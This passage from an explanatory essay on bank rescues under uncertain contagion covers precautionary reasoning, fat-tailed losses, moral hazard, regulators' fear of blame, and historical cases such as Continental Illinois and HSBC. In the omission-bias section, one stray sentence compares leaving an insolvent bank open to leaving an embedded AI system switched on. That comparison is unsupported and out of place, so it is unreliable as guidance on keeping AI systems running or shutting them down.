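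Neil Manson, another philosopher, raised that problem in 2002. If a rule requires precautions against any activity that might lead to catastrophe, however weak the evidence, it also forbids the precautions, because any precaution might lead to catastrophe too. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* makes the same objection, that the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". In banking, nobody can rule out that a rescue will persuade every large bank that it can borrow without limit, and so cause a worse crisis ten years later, or that a government will take on so many bank debts that it can no longer pay its own.

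A strict version of the principle, which Martin Peterson proposed in 2003, shows how this happens. Under his version, decision-makers should rule out any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below some floor. With the floor set at a loss of 900, an official using the original table would rule out letting the firm fail, leaving only rescue. If the rescue might not work, she would have to rule that out too and would have no options left.

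Daniel Steel's 2014 answer is to require proportionality, which has two parts. The first is consistency, meaning that a version of the precautionary principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. If the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a rescue, it also rules the rescue out, because the rescue could lead to a government default. Officials therefore have to demand stronger evidence, and Steel would have them choose the weakest standard that avoids this contradiction. They might require a plausible mechanism and some sign that it is operating, such as lenders already leaving similar banks. Rescue would pass if the danger of a run met that standard and the danger of a government default did not.

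The second part is efficiency, which means officials should take the cheapest precaution that passes the first test. If selling the failing firm to a rival, backed by a small public loan, would prevent the cascade as reliably as guaranteeing all the firm's debts, they should arrange the sale.

Steel's approach seems to be the best available reply to objections like Manson's, though much of the difficulty then becomes deciding what counts as enough evidence.

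### Fat tails and "unbounded" losses

So far the worst outcome has been 1,000. Many arguments for rescue depend on the idea that nobody knows the worst outcome, so no single number can represent it.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman made an influential version of this argument about climate change. His version depends on how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a firm's failure causes a loss of 1,000, a 0.1 percent chance of 10,000, a 0.01 percent chance of 100,000, and so on. Each loss is ten times larger than the one before and ten times less likely, so each adds 10 to the expected cost. If the series never ends, the expected cost has no limit, and any finite price for a rescue is worth paying. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. If each loss were instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, the expected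 cost would be only about 11.

Weitzman argued that people estimating an unfamiliar danger from limited data should expect a fat tail. He also assumed that extra money matters more to people as they become poorer. If its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, even a tiny chance of ruin can dominate the calculation. He accepted that some limit must apply in practice, but the result then depends heavily on where the analyst sets it.

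William Nordhaus replied that the infinite loss follows only under special assumptions about how fat the tail is and how bad the very worst outcomes are. Under those assumptions, society should spend almost everything it has on any danger with a sufficiently fat tail, including some very remote ones. He added that people can learn about a slow danger and change course. They have less chance to do so in a bank run, which may be over before anyone has learned much.

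Robert Pindyck argued that once there is a limit on how bad things can get, a fat tail has no special importance. A more ordinary distribution can justify just as much spending if it makes a large loss likely enough. He also noted that society faces many possible catastrophes and can't spend without limit on each. Sunstein similarly objects that a society following the worst-case rule might spend so much on eliminating every potentially catastrophic hazard that it has nothing left for dangers that are almost certain to occur.

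The losses from a firm's failure have a limit. If each unit in the example is $1 billion, the rescue costs $50 billion. With the fat-tailed series above, letting the firm fail has an expected cost of about $40 billion if losses stop at $100 trillion, which is somewhat less than the world produces in a year. Rescue is still the worse choice, and for it to be the better one, this series would have to continue to a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 quadrillion, or roughly 80 years of world output. No bank failure could cause such a loss. A simple 5 percent chance of losing $1 trillion, with no tail at all, raises the expected cost to about $60 billion and makes rescue the better choice, which illustrates Pindyck's point.

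The damage from a firm's failure is always finite. Calling it "unbounded" only means that officials don't know how large it could be, and they can still work with rough estimates. The New York Fed could lose at most $29 billion on its Bear Stearns loan. Ignoring the smaller cost of a contained failure, even a certain loss of the full $29 billion would be worth bearing for at least a 10 percent chance of preventing $300 billion of damage, or a 1 percent chance of preventing $3 trillion. An official who thinks $3 trillion is realistic needs very little evidence that a cascade is likely, though she does need some evidence for the $3 trillion estimate.

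### Letting the first firm fail in order to learn

Officials can also let the first firm fail and wait to see whether others get into trouble, as in Nosal and Ordoñez's model. An invented example shows when waiting is the better choice. A distressed bank needs 100 to finish a project that will pay 150. If a healthy bank takes over the project and funds it, society gains 50. If the government funds it, the taxes do 20 of extra harm, so the gain is only 30. The government can't target its help, so if the other bank is healthy, it also gets support it doesn't need, which wastes another 20.

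| Gain to society | Only the first bank is in trouble | Both banks are in trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue at once | 10 | 60 |
| Wait | 50 | 30 |

The government does better by waiting unless it thinks there is more than a 57 percent chance that both banks are in trouble. That is far higher than the 4 percent in the earlier example.

The difference comes from what waiting puts at risk. In this model, the first bank's failure doesn't hurt the second, so the government loses one project at most and can still save the other. With contagion, waiting can lead to larger losses. If officials in the earlier table's example could let the firm fail and then stop a cascade partway, for a total cost of 310, waiting would cost 10 if the damage stayed contained and 310 if it didn't. Waiting would then beat an immediate rescue as long as the chance of a cascade was below about 13 percent. If officials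 couldn't stop a cascade once it had started, that threshold would fall back to 4 percent. Waiting is therefore most attractive when trouble spreads slowly and officials can step in later.

Letting the first bank fail also changes how banks behave beforehand. In the model, the bank with the least cash runs into trouble first. If the government would rescue it immediately, neither bank has a reason to hold cash. If the government would let the first bank fail and save the second, each bank wants to hold slightly more cash than its rival. They keep raising their holdings until both have enough to finish their own projects, and neither needs a rescue. Nosal and Ordoñez call this strategic restraint. The result is the same as if the government had made a binding promise never to rescue anyone, even though everyone knows it would rescue the second bank.

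The effect is weaker when luck also affects how much cash a bank has left, because a little extra saving no longer guarantees second place, so banks save less. The effect is stronger with many banks, because the government is then more confident of finding a healthy buyer and has more to gain from learning what is wrong.

One very large bank can undo the incentive for banks to limit their risk. Its rivals may be too small to take it over, so the government is likely to rescue it even if it is the first to get into trouble. It can therefore borrow heavily. Smaller banks then take more risk too, because they only have to look slightly safer than the large one. The argument for rescue under unknown contagion usually concerns firms this large.

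The model also assumes that the government can't keep a bank going with incremental support while it investigates. Nosal and Ordoñez think this is realistic for firms that depend heavily on overnight borrowing. But the New York Fed's short loan to Bear Stearns kept the firm going for a weekend. When a small loan can delay a failure without committing officials to a full rescue, they can learn something before deciding whether to let the firm fail.

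### When rescue becomes a habit

Rescue can be the right choice in each emergency and still be a bad policy. In the original table, with a 5 percent chance of a cascade, letting the firm fail has an expected cost of 59.5, while rescuing it costs 50. But firms that expect help take more risk, so one large firm might get into trouble each decade if governments never rescue anyone, and two if they always do. Never rescuing would then cost 59.5 a decade on average, and always rescuing would cost 100. Yet an official faced with a failing firm would still save an expected 9.5 by rescuing it. Sunstein (2003) uses the term "system neglect" for failing to consider the wider effects of regulation, and an official who looks only at the current emergency makes this kind of mistake.

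The promise of a rescue can also lead banks to take less risk. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, start from the fact that a well-run bank can fail because another bank fails. A bank has less reason to spend money on checking borrowers carefully if it may collapse anyway. A promise of rescue protects careful banks from contagion, which gives them more reason to be careful. But if a bank's owners keep some of their profits after a rescue, they also have less to fear from their own mistakes.

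In the model, a higher chance of rescue makes a bank more careful, for a given level of care at the other bank, when

*α*(1 − *q*) > *δ*

Here *q* is the probability that the other bank's loans succeed, *α* is the probability that its failure would spread, and *δ* is the share of profits that owners keep after a rescue. Suppose the other bank has a 20 percent chance of failing, and its failure would spread half the time. The left side is then 10 percent, so the promise makes the bank more careful if owners keep 5 percent of their profits after a rescue, but less careful if they keep 30 percent.

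Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski warn against reading this as a dismissal of moral hazard. They expect the insurance effect to outweigh moral hazard mainly when a financial system is already close to a crisis and the rules for dealing with failed banks leave owners very little. The insurance effect can disappear if banks can protect themselves from one another cheaply, because a promise of rescue then discourages them from doing so. The model also assumes that rescues always stop contagion, which favours the insurance effect. It still offers a practical lesson, that governments may do better to make rescues painful for owners than to make them difficult to carry out.

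Another way to limit the damage is to have other banks contribute to the rescue. Bernard and colleagues model this as a negotiation. The regulator proposes a contribution for each bank, and the banks accept or refuse. The regulator then decides whether to go ahead, pay for the whole rescue, or do nothing. A bank will contribute no more than it would lose in a cascade. If ten banks would each lose 20 and the rescue costs 50, three could cover it, so each hopes that others will volunteer. A single bank facing a loss of 60 cannot rely on others to pay. Contributions are easier to raise when the losses would fall on a few creditors. In the 1998 rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, the New York Fed first approached 16 banks. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers refused, and the other 14 covered their shares.

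The banks have a reason to contribute to a rescue only if they believe the regulator might do nothing, and they believe that only when a public rescue would cost more than doing nothing. In the model, the regulator knows every bank's finances, and the banks know what she knows. When contagion is unknown, they have to guess how dangerous she thinks the failure would be. With the numbers in the original table, and assuming she minimises expected cost, her threat to do nothing is credible only if they think she puts the chance of a cascade below 4 percent. If they know she follows the worst-case rule, they can be sure she will pay the 50 herself, so they have no reason to contribute.

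## How does fear of blame affect the choice?

The official in these examples has considered only what the public could lose, but a real official could also lose her career and reputation. If she allows a collapse, people can see it and blame her. It is harder to blame her for an unnecessary rescue, because if no cascade follows, she can say that she prevented one, and nobody can check what would have happened without the rescue.

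### How much blame it takes

In the original example, letting a firm fail costs the public 10 if the damage stays contained and 1,000 if it spreads, while a rescue costs 50. Rescue is the better choice when the chance of a cascade is above about 4 percent. Now suppose the official dreads the blame for a cascade as much as a further public loss of 1,000. She then counts a cascade as 2,000 and rescues the firm when the chance of a cascade is above 40/1,990, or about 2 percent. If the true chance is 3 percent, she rescues the firm even though the public would be better off without the rescue.

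She may also expect some blame for a rescue. If she counts blame for a cascade as a cost of *B* and blame for a rescue as a cost of *b*, she rescues the firm when the chance of a cascade is above

(40 + *b*) / (990 + *B*)

| Blame for a cascade (*B*) | Blame for a rescue (*b*) | She rescues above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 7% |

Even a little blame for rescuing has a large effect on the official's choice, because she takes it every time she rescues a firm but takes the blame for a cascade only if one happens. With these costs, the two kinds of blame cancel out when a cascade brings roughly 25 times as much blame as a rescue. If it brings only ten times as much, fear of blame makes her too reluctant to rescue. So the fourth premise of the case for rescue requires officials to be blamed so much more for cascades than for rescues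 that the difference outweighs how rarely cascades happen.

### Regulators who protect their reputations

In 1993 the economists Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor modelled a regulator who wants outsiders to think she is good at her job. She monitors a bank's risk-taking and later decides how far its capital can fall before she closes it. The public would want her to close it once its owners have so little to lose that they would gamble on bad investments. But closing the bank suggests that she monitored it badly, so she waits too long. Banks expect this and take more risk from the start. In *Bank regulation and banking stability* (2014), Boot and Thakor note that regulators now have more ways to deal with a troubled bank, which makes this conflict of interest harder to contain.

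The regulator in Morrison and White's model, who has no career at stake, protects her reputation for the public's sake, because savers rely on her to license only sound banks.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can justify keeping quiet. Suppose savers are 85 percent sure that the regulator is competent. A competent regulator gives 90 percent of her licences to sound banks and an incompetent one only 50 percent, though both are equally good at audits. Sound banks fail 10 percent of the time and unsound ones 50 percent. An audit then reveals that one bank is unsound. If the regulator closes it, savers learn that she licensed an unsound bank, which an incompetent regulator does five times as often as a competent one, so they become only 53 percent sure that she is competent. If she says nothing and the bank later fails, they are still 73 percent sure, because the bank might have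 been sound and failed through bad luck.

In one example that fits the model, savers can earn 6 percent elsewhere. A new bank offers them an expected return of nearly 8 percent if they are 73 percent sure of the regulator, but only about 4 percent if they are 53 percent sure. Closing the unsound bank would therefore stop savers from funding the next one. They would withhold their money because they ignore the profit the new bank's owners would have made. Society would save $5 for every $100 invested in the unsound bank but lose nearly $10 per $100 on the next bank, so the regulator serves the public by staying silent.

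Hiding bad banks also does harm, because savers who expect a regulator to do so are less willing to deposit money in the first place. Morrison and White therefore favour requiring the regulator to be open where the public has little trust in her, and letting her act secretly where it has moderate trust. Where trust is high, the policy makes no difference.

Morrison and White apply the idea to Britain. In September 2007 the Bank of England announced emergency funding for the mortgage lender Northern Rock, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Bank later lent secretly to two larger banks, HBOS and RBS, and neither had such a run. Secrecy may explain the difference, but Britain had also made its deposit insurance more generous by the time of the secret loans. Morrison and White also cite research that found more contagion among American banks than among European ones, although European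 banks typically lend each other more. Banks in different European countries had different regulators, which would fit the theory, but those countries also had different economies.

*The Value of Opacity in a Banking Crisis* (Anderson, 2020) offers better evidence for secrecy. It reports that suppressing information about banks' balance sheets during a crisis had a significant positive effect on deposits. Secrecy can also fail. During a run on Continental Illinois in May 1984, the bank's federal regulator took the unusual step of publicly denying that it had sought help for the bank, but the rescue became public anyway.

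Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a regulator is hiding a bad bank to save her career or to protect other banks, because the action is the same and secrecy prevents anyone from checking. Kane (2020), in *Masters of Illusion*, takes a much less charitable view than Morrison and White. He argues that policymakers want flexible accounting because it lets bankers and regulators slow the release of bad news about distressed banks, particularly very large ones.

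### What a rescue tells everyone else

A regulator can also have a reputation for how easily she can fund a rescue. *Information Management in Banking Crises* (Shapiro and Skeie, 2013) studies a regulator who deals with two banks in turn. Only she knows how much it costs her to put public money into a bank, including the political difficulty of getting the money. Depositors at the second bank use her treatment of the first to judge whether she would save theirs, and the second bank's owners use it to judge whether they can gamble at her expense.

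Even a small chance of rescue can reassure depositors. Suppose a depositor can withdraw $1 now, or wait and collect $1.05 if the bank can pay. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the bank is weak. Half the time the economy turns bad, and a weak bank then pays her only 85 cents. Without a rescue, waiting is worth 99 cents on average, so she withdraws. She waits if she thinks a weak bank has at least a one-in-six chance of being rescued.

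A regulator who can barely afford rescues may therefore save the first troubled bank so that she looks richer than she is. Shapiro and Skeie think Ireland did this when it guaranteed banks that were too large for it to support. The guarantee prevented runs until the European Union stepped in. If bank owners know that a regulator can easily afford rescues, they will take more risk, so she may refuse to help a bad bank in order to look tough. Shapiro and Skeie think this influenced the decision not to rescue Lehman Brothers, though they admit that the effect is hard to isolate.

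In this model, a regulator's concern for her reputation can make her more or less likely to rescue a bank, depending on whether she worries more about panicking depositors or reckless owners. Panic seems likely to be the more urgent worry on the weekend after a large failure. In a quiet year with one weak bank, she could more safely let it fail as a warning to other owners.

### Elections and bank closures

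If officials fear blame, they should be especially keen to avoid bad news before an election. Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, tested this on the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging-market countries from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks in the sample. They were much less likely to do so before an election than after it, even controlling for the economy and the bank's health.

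*Too Many to Fail?*, by Brown and Dinç, measures delay in admitting that a bank has failed, which isn't the same as a preference for rescue. In 34 of the 40 cases, the government took the bank over and kept it running, so governments were often delaying the rescue itself. The banks had lost an average of 1.9 percent of their assets a year, and Brown and Dinç infer that many had been losing money for several years before anyone intervened.

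The later study also found that governments were slower to act when other banks were weak. As the health of a country's other banks improved from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the rate at which its government took over or closed banks rose by about 15 to 40 percent. The effect remained after Brown and Dinç controlled for fear of contagion, an obvious explanation. It was stronger where the government had a large budget deficit, so some governments may have delayed because they couldn't afford to intervene.

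Liu and Ngo (2013), in *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure*, looked for the same pattern in the United States, where state governors face elections in different years. They estimate that a bank was about 45 percent less likely to fail in the year before such an election. The raw counts differ only slightly, with 941 banks failing in the year before an election for governor and 963 in the year after, between 1934 and 2012. The estimate is based on 1,966 failures between 1976 and 2010 and adjusts for the banks' finances and for two crises in which most of the failures occurred. These adjustments are reasonable, but the result deserves some caution because it appears only after they are made.

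It is also unclear whether fear of voters explains the delay. Voters should matter most in a close race, but Liu and Ngo found that close races had no significant effect. The reduction roughly doubled where the governor's party controlled both houses of the state legislature, and those states accounted for the whole effect. Governors with that much control may simply have been better able to interfere.

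Liu and Ngo give a federal example of such interference. In January 2009 the FDIC tried to seize AmTrust, a savings bank in Cleveland, but a local congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to block the seizure. The FDIC seized the bank 11 months later. AmTrust's equity had dropped by $667 million over the year, and its failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion. The delay kept a local employer open longer, but left the FDIC to pay for what the bank lost in the meantime.

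### Voters and managers

In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US spending on natural disasters with county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A politician seeking votes would therefore spend too little on preparation and more on relief after a disaster.

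How the study applies to bank rescues depends on who feels helped. Disaster relief goes to people who have visibly lost their homes, while a bank rescue sends money to a bank and protects people who may never learn that they were in danger. Voters may treat a rescue more like disaster preparation and give officials no credit for it. The study does suggest that officials have little to gain from making banks easier to close before a crisis, which leaves them with worse choices when one comes.

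In a survey published in 2019, Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 950 managers in a large public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager knowingly passes over the best option for the organisation to protect herself. About 80 percent admitted that at least one of their ten most important decisions of the past year was defensive, and on average they put the share at one in four. People may under-report such behaviour, so the true figure could be higher. But few managers face anything like a bank collapse, and we can't tell from the survey whether a regulator protecting herself would rescue a bank or let it fail.

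### Rescuers get blamed too

The 2008 rescue programme in the United States suggests that politicians can be heavily blamed for a rescue. In late September, five weeks before an election, the government asked Congress for $700 billion to support the financial system. The House of Representatives rejected the plan by 228 votes to 205. The statistician Nate Silver counted 38 members in close races, who had the most to fear from voters, and only 8 of them voted for the plan. The other members split almost evenly, with 197 for and 198 against.

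Share prices fell sharply after the vote, and four days later the House passed a revised plan by 263 to 171. The fall may have made members more afraid of being blamed for a collapse, though the revised plan also contained new concessions.

Supporting the programme remained a liability after the panic had ended. In 2010 Utah Republicans refused to renominate Senator Bob Bennett, and his vote for the rescue was one of their main complaints. The banks eventually repaid more than the government had put into them, but much of the anger was about fairness, which repayment didn't address. Rescuers can also be blamed for the terms they set. In *On the Politics of Financial Meltdowns*, Desai recalls the huge protests in Korea, Indonesia and Thailand after 1997 against the economic programmes led by the International Monetary Fund.

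Elected politicians may therefore be more inclined to oppose a rescue, and appointed regulators to support one. A member of the House casts one of more than 400 votes, and can oppose a rescue while hoping that it passes. The head of a central bank can't share responsibility for a collapse as easily, and voters can't remove her.

### Acting and standing by

People often judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm allowed by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. In an experiment that Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published in 1990, participants imagined a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children itself. Many refused the vaccine unless it would kill far fewer than 10. Other researchers have argued that the wording of such questions exaggerates the effect, so its size is uncertain.

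The effect of omission bias on a rescue depends on what happens if the official does nothing. Without a loan, Bear Stearns would have gone bankrupt on Friday morning, so omission bias would have made it easier to let the firm fail. An insolvent bank with insured deposits can keep going for years by using new deposits to pay its old debts, until a regulator steps in. Omission bias then favours leaving the bank open, just as it favours leaving an embedded AI system switched on.

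Expectations can reverse the bias. In 2002 Marcel Zeelenberg and his colleagues asked people about football coaches whose teams had lost two matches in a row. Participants expected more regret from a coach who had changed nothing after the first defeat than from one who had changed the team. Once everyone expects a central bank to act, doing nothing may look like a decision, and an official who stands by while a bank fails may not be protected from blame.

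### HSBC in 2012

HSBC was in no danger of failing unless US prosecutors acted against it. The London-based bank was one of the largest in the world. In December 2012 it admitted to breaking American sanctions and to having such weak controls that drug traffickers had moved at least $881 million through its US bank. It agreed to pay $1.92 billion. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charges after five years if the bank kept to the terms.

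The alternative, seeking a conviction, could have led to a collapse in several steps. A conviction for money laundering would have required a federal regulator, the Comptroller of the Currency, to hold a hearing on whether to revoke the US bank's licence. Without it, HSBC could lose access to dollar payments, its customers and lenders might leave, and other banks might then suffer losses. Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, said HSBC would almost certainly have lost its US licence, and that this would have threatened the bank's survival and destabilised the whole banking system. The next March, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might harm the national or even the world economy. He later said that no bank was too big to prosecute.

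British officials had given a similar warning. In September 2012 the finance minister, George Osborne, wrote to Bernanke at the Federal Reserve that prosecuting HSBC could have "very serious implications for financial and economic stability". Osborne had his own reason to worry, since Britain would probably have had to deal with the bank if it collapsed.

In 2016 the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published a report on the decision. The staff found that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution, and that senior officials had overruled it because they feared for the financial system. They also concluded that Britain's financial regulator had influenced the outcome, and that Holder had misled Congress about the reasons. The report is a partisan document about a Democratic administration, published in an election year. The Justice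 Department had not handed over its records, so the staff relied heavily on the Treasury's. But the central finding fits what Breuer and Holder had already said in public.

Nobody seems to have produced a reliable estimate of the damage. David Cohen, a senior Treasury official, told a Senate committee in 2013 that prosecutors had asked his department how a criminal case would affect the financial system. The Treasury had replied that there were too many unknowns to give meaningful guidance. Lawyers for an accused company also have a strong incentive to make its failure sound contagious. Breuer said in a speech a few months before the settlement that he regularly heard people arguing against charges predict that companies would fail and markets would suffer.

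The case for sparing HSBC was weaker than the case for rescuing Bear Stearns in one important respect, because prosecutors had months to investigate, while officials had only a weekend to decide on Bear Stearns. The law required only a hearing on HSBC's licence, so prosecutors could have asked the Comptroller whether he would take it away. American authorities controlled the first two steps in the feared collapse, and could have tried to agree on a way to punish the bank without closing it. When Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in 2014 to helping Americans evade tax, regulators let it keep its licence and it stayed in business, though that was an easier case because a tax conviction doesn't trigger the same hearing.

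Fear of blame may have affected the decision, but the public record doesn't show how much it mattered compared with sincere concern. A prosecutor whose charges brought down HSBC would have been the obvious person to blame, and omission bias would have made that blame worse. Critics also blamed the officials for holding back, accusing them of treating large banks as "too big to jail", and Congress was still investigating them more than three years later.

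## Have the feared cascades turned out to be real?

A rescue removes the best evidence about whether it was necessary, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. In 1984 American regulators rescued Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank. The FDIC's chairman told Congress that the cost of other banks failing in turn would have been "incalculable" (Isaac, 1984, *Federal Assistance to Continental Illinois Corporation and Continental Illinois National Bank*). A year later Fernand St Germain, chairman of the House Banking Committee, said the banking system would have survived without the rescue (Los Angeles Times, 1985, *House Panel Claims U.S. Won't Let Big Banks Fail*).

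Counting the failures that governments allowed doesn't solve the problem, because officials tend to let a firm fail when they expect little damage and to rescue it when they expect a lot. Most of these failures could therefore have been harmless even if the rescued firms were dangerous.

Researchers have three partial ways around this. They can use a rescued firm's records to calculate what its creditors would have lost if it had failed. They can study failures that officials allowed, especially sudden ones unrelated to the health of other firms. Or they can compare places where officials handled the same crisis differently.

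### The rescue of Continental Illinois

Continental was the seventh-largest bank in the United States, with about $40 billion in assets. It almost tripled its lending to American businesses between 1976 and 1981 and bought $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that failed in July 1982. Illinois law barred banks from opening branches, so Continental had few ordinary savers. Instead, it borrowed from other banks, companies and foreign investors, and by 1984 it had to raise about $8 billion every day.

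In early May 1984, rumours spread that Continental was close to bankruptcy, and foreign lenders began to withdraw their money. The bank lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*. A $4.5 billion loan package from 16 large banks did not stop the run. On 17 May the FDIC and a group of banks put $2 billion into Continental, and the Federal Reserve promised to meet any unusual need for cash. The FDIC also guaranteed all of Continental's depositors and general creditors, though its insurance limit was normally $100,000.

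The regulators spent two months looking for a buyer and found none. In July the FDIC agreed to take over $4.5 billion of bad loans and put $1 billion of new capital into Continental's parent company, in return for the right to own 80 percent of it. The top managers lost their jobs and the shareholders eventually lost their investment.

Isaac's main argument concerned small banks that used Continental for payment processing and other services. Almost 2,300 of them together had nearly $6 billion in Continental. For 66 of these banks, the amount exceeded their capital, and for another 113 it was between half and all of their capital. Isaac testified that "hundreds" of small banks would have been hit particularly hard. Nosal and Ordoñez also quote him as saying that his staff's best estimates, based on "sparse numbers", were that more than 2,000 banks "might be threatened or brought down".

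### How many banks would have failed with it?

A bank that had placed twice its equity capital in Continental would have failed if Continental had repaid less than half of it. The FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"* recounts that the House committee's staff objected that the regulators' figures ignored both deposit insurance and the money creditors would recover from Continental's assets. The staff estimated how many banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 10 percent or 60 percent. The last row below adds the case in which creditors recovered nothing.

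| Creditors' loss | A bank fails if its money in Continental exceeded | Banks that would fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 times its capital | 0 |
| 60% | 1.7 times its capital | 27 |
| 100% | its capital | 66 |

At the 60 percent loss rate, another 56 banks would have lost at least half their capital. But even a total loss would have directly bankrupted only 66 banks, far fewer than 2,000. Those 66 had combined assets of almost $5 billion, about an eighth of Continental's. Their failures could have caused others, though small local banks seldom owed much to other banks.

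Isaac replied that he had never suggested all the exposed banks would fail, but that they would probably have lost more than $1 billion, causing a number of failures. A $1 billion loss on their $6 billion exposure to Continental is about 17 percent. At that rate, a bank would have failed only if its exposure was at least roughly six times its capital. Deposit insurance would have made little difference, because it would have covered at most $230 million ($100,000 for each of 2,300 banks). The dispute was therefore mainly about how much creditors would recover.

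The rescue cost less than many people had feared. The House Banking Committee's staff report *Continental Illinois National Bank* (1985) cited an estimate that the rescue might cost $3.8 billion. The FDIC later put its loss at about $1.1 billion, or 3.3 percent of Continental's assets. The economic cost was probably somewhat higher, since that figure leaves out the return an investor would have demanded for taking the same risk.

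A sudden liquidation could have cost creditors much more than 3 percent. Several other large American banks that failed over the next decade cost the FDIC 3 to 23 percent of their assets. Losses in that range would probably have made only a few of Continental's small creditors insolvent. A 60 percent loss is hard to believe for a bank whose assets still exceeded its debts on paper.

### Frozen money and panic

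A bank can also fail because it can't get at its money in time. Isaac warned that a bankruptcy would tie up more than $30 billion of claims for years. A small bank that eventually got back 95 cents on the dollar might still have been unable to pay its own depositors in the meantime.

The FDIC had been testing a remedy for this. In a "modified payoff", it immediately paid uninsured creditors the share it expected them to recover. It used the method in 9 of the 17 bank failures between mid-March and mid-May 1984. Isaac said the agency could not yet manage it for a bank of Continental's size. Some of the damage he feared would therefore have come from the agency's lack of preparation.

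Recalculating losses also can't show whether lenders would have panicked. The regulators worried about First Chicago, Manufacturers Hanover and Bank of America, which investors already considered weak. A week after the rescue began, rumours about Manufacturers Hanover's funding sent its shares down 11 percent in a day, and the shares of other large banks fell too. So fear was spreading even though the FDIC had promised to protect Continental's creditors, and it might have spread much further without that promise.

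Several researchers have looked for signs of this fear in share prices. If investors expected a cascade, other banks' shares should have dropped as Continental's troubles grew. Federal Reserve History describes the evidence as mixed but generally weak. Larry Wall and David Peterson pointed out in 1990 that bad news about Latin American debt reached markets in the same weeks, which could explain some of the falls. But investors who expected a rescue had little reason to sell, so calm markets don't show that a failure would have been harmless.

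The FDIC seems to have greatly overstated the threat from direct losses. Its fear of a wider run was more plausible, and nobody has been able to test it.

### An Indian bank that failed through fraud

In March 2001 the Madhavpura Mercantile Cooperative Bank, in the Indian state of Gujarat, failed after breaking lending rules to make large loans to a stockbroker. Other banks had lent it money. *Interbank Contagion at Work* (Iyer and Peydro, 2011) used the failure to test whether trouble spreads through loans between banks.

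The fraud made this a better test than most bank failures. When a bank fails because property prices have fallen, other banks often hold similar loans, and their depositors may be leaving because of those loans, whether or not the banks have lent to each other. Fraud at one bank is much weaker evidence about the quality of loans elsewhere. Iyer and Peydro had detailed records of how much each surviving bank had lent to the failed one, so they could compare withdrawals at banks with large and small exposures.

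Banks with more money in the failed bank were more likely to suffer large withdrawals, especially if their own finances were already weak. Links among the surviving banks spread the shock further, and there were some signs of harm to the wider economy.

One possible objection is that careless banks might both lend to a dishonest rival and give depositors other reasons to leave. An earlier version of the study, *Interbank Contagion*, addressed this by predicting each bank's exposure to Madhavpura, the failed bank, from its lending to all the other banks. A bank that lends a lot to other banks is likely to have lent to Madhavpura too, even if it was no more careless than its rivals.

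These results show that a table of losses can miss part of the damage, because depositors may leave a bank that could have absorbed its loss. Some of the 179 banks most exposed to Continental could therefore have faced runs of their own, though a bank can survive large withdrawals. The danger was probably smaller than in Gujarat, since many savers at small American banks had full insurance. The Indian depositors were more likely to leave banks that had lent to Madhavpura, particularly weak ones, so the contagion was much narrower than a general panic.

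### One state with two policies

In a 2009 study, the economic historians Gary Richardson and William Troost described an unusually good comparison in Mississippi, which is split between two Federal Reserve districts. The Atlanta Fed, which covered the south of the state, believed in lending freely to banks that were short of cash during a panic. The St. Louis Fed, which covered the north, believed that a central bank should lend less when business slowed.

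Caldwell and Company, a Nashville financial firm that controlled a large group of banks across the South, collapsed in November 1930. More than 100 banks closed within weeks, and the panic reached Mississippi. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta quickly lent to banks in need, but the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis did not.

| Mississippi | North (St. Louis Fed) | South (Atlanta Fed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
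| Banks open in July 1930 | 165 | 135 |
| Banks open in July 1931 | 132 | 121 |
| Fall in number of banks | 20% | 10% |
| Wholesale firms in 1929 | 930 | 783 |
| Wholesale firms in 1933 | 607 | 641 |
| Fall in number of wholesale firms | 35% | 18% |

If the north had lost banks at the southern rate, it would have lost about 17 instead of 33, so roughly half of the northern closures might have been avoidable. The larger fall in wholesale firms suggests that the closures also hurt businesses that relied on the banks, although other differences between the two areas could have contributed.

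The timing supports Richardson and Troost's explanation. The number of banks had changed little in either half of the state in the year before the panic. St. Louis began lending more freely in mid-1931, and after that banks closed at similar rates in both halves. If Atlanta had only been keeping hopeless banks alive for a few months, southern banks should have closed faster than northern ones in that later period.

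This is still a comparison of about 300 banks in one farming state. There was also no federal deposit insurance in 1930, so even people with small savings had a reason to join a bank run.

The Mississippi study is good evidence that panic can close banks that would otherwise survive, and that a central bank can prevent some of those closures after the first failure. It doesn't show that officials should have saved Caldwell. Neither Reserve Bank saved the firm, and the Atlanta Reserve Bank lent to other banks in danger only after Caldwell had collapsed.

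### Helwege's case against the domino theory

Helwege argues that financial firms rarely cause one another to fail. She distinguishes contagion through unpaid debts from "information contagion", in which investors learn from one firm's trouble that other firms have similar problems. Unpaid debts can cause a cascade only if the first firm is large, it loses much of its value, and its creditors have a large part of their own money at risk in it. She thinks this combination is very unusual.

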